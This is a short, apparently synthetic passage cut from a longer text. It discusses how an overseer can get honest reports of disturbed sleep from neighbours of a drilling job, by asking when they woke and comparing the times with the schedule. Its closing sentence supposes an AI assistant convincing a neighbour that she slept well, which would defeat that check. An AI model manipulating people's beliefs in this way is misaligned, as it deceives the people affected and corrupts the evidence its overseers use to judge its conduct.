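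Changed reactions are harder to deal with, since a neighbour who blames the heat for her bad night will do so even in private. The overseer can avoid this problem by asking when she woke, rather than what woke her, and comparing the times with the drilling schedule across many jobs. This doesn't help if the assistant has convinced her that she slept well.
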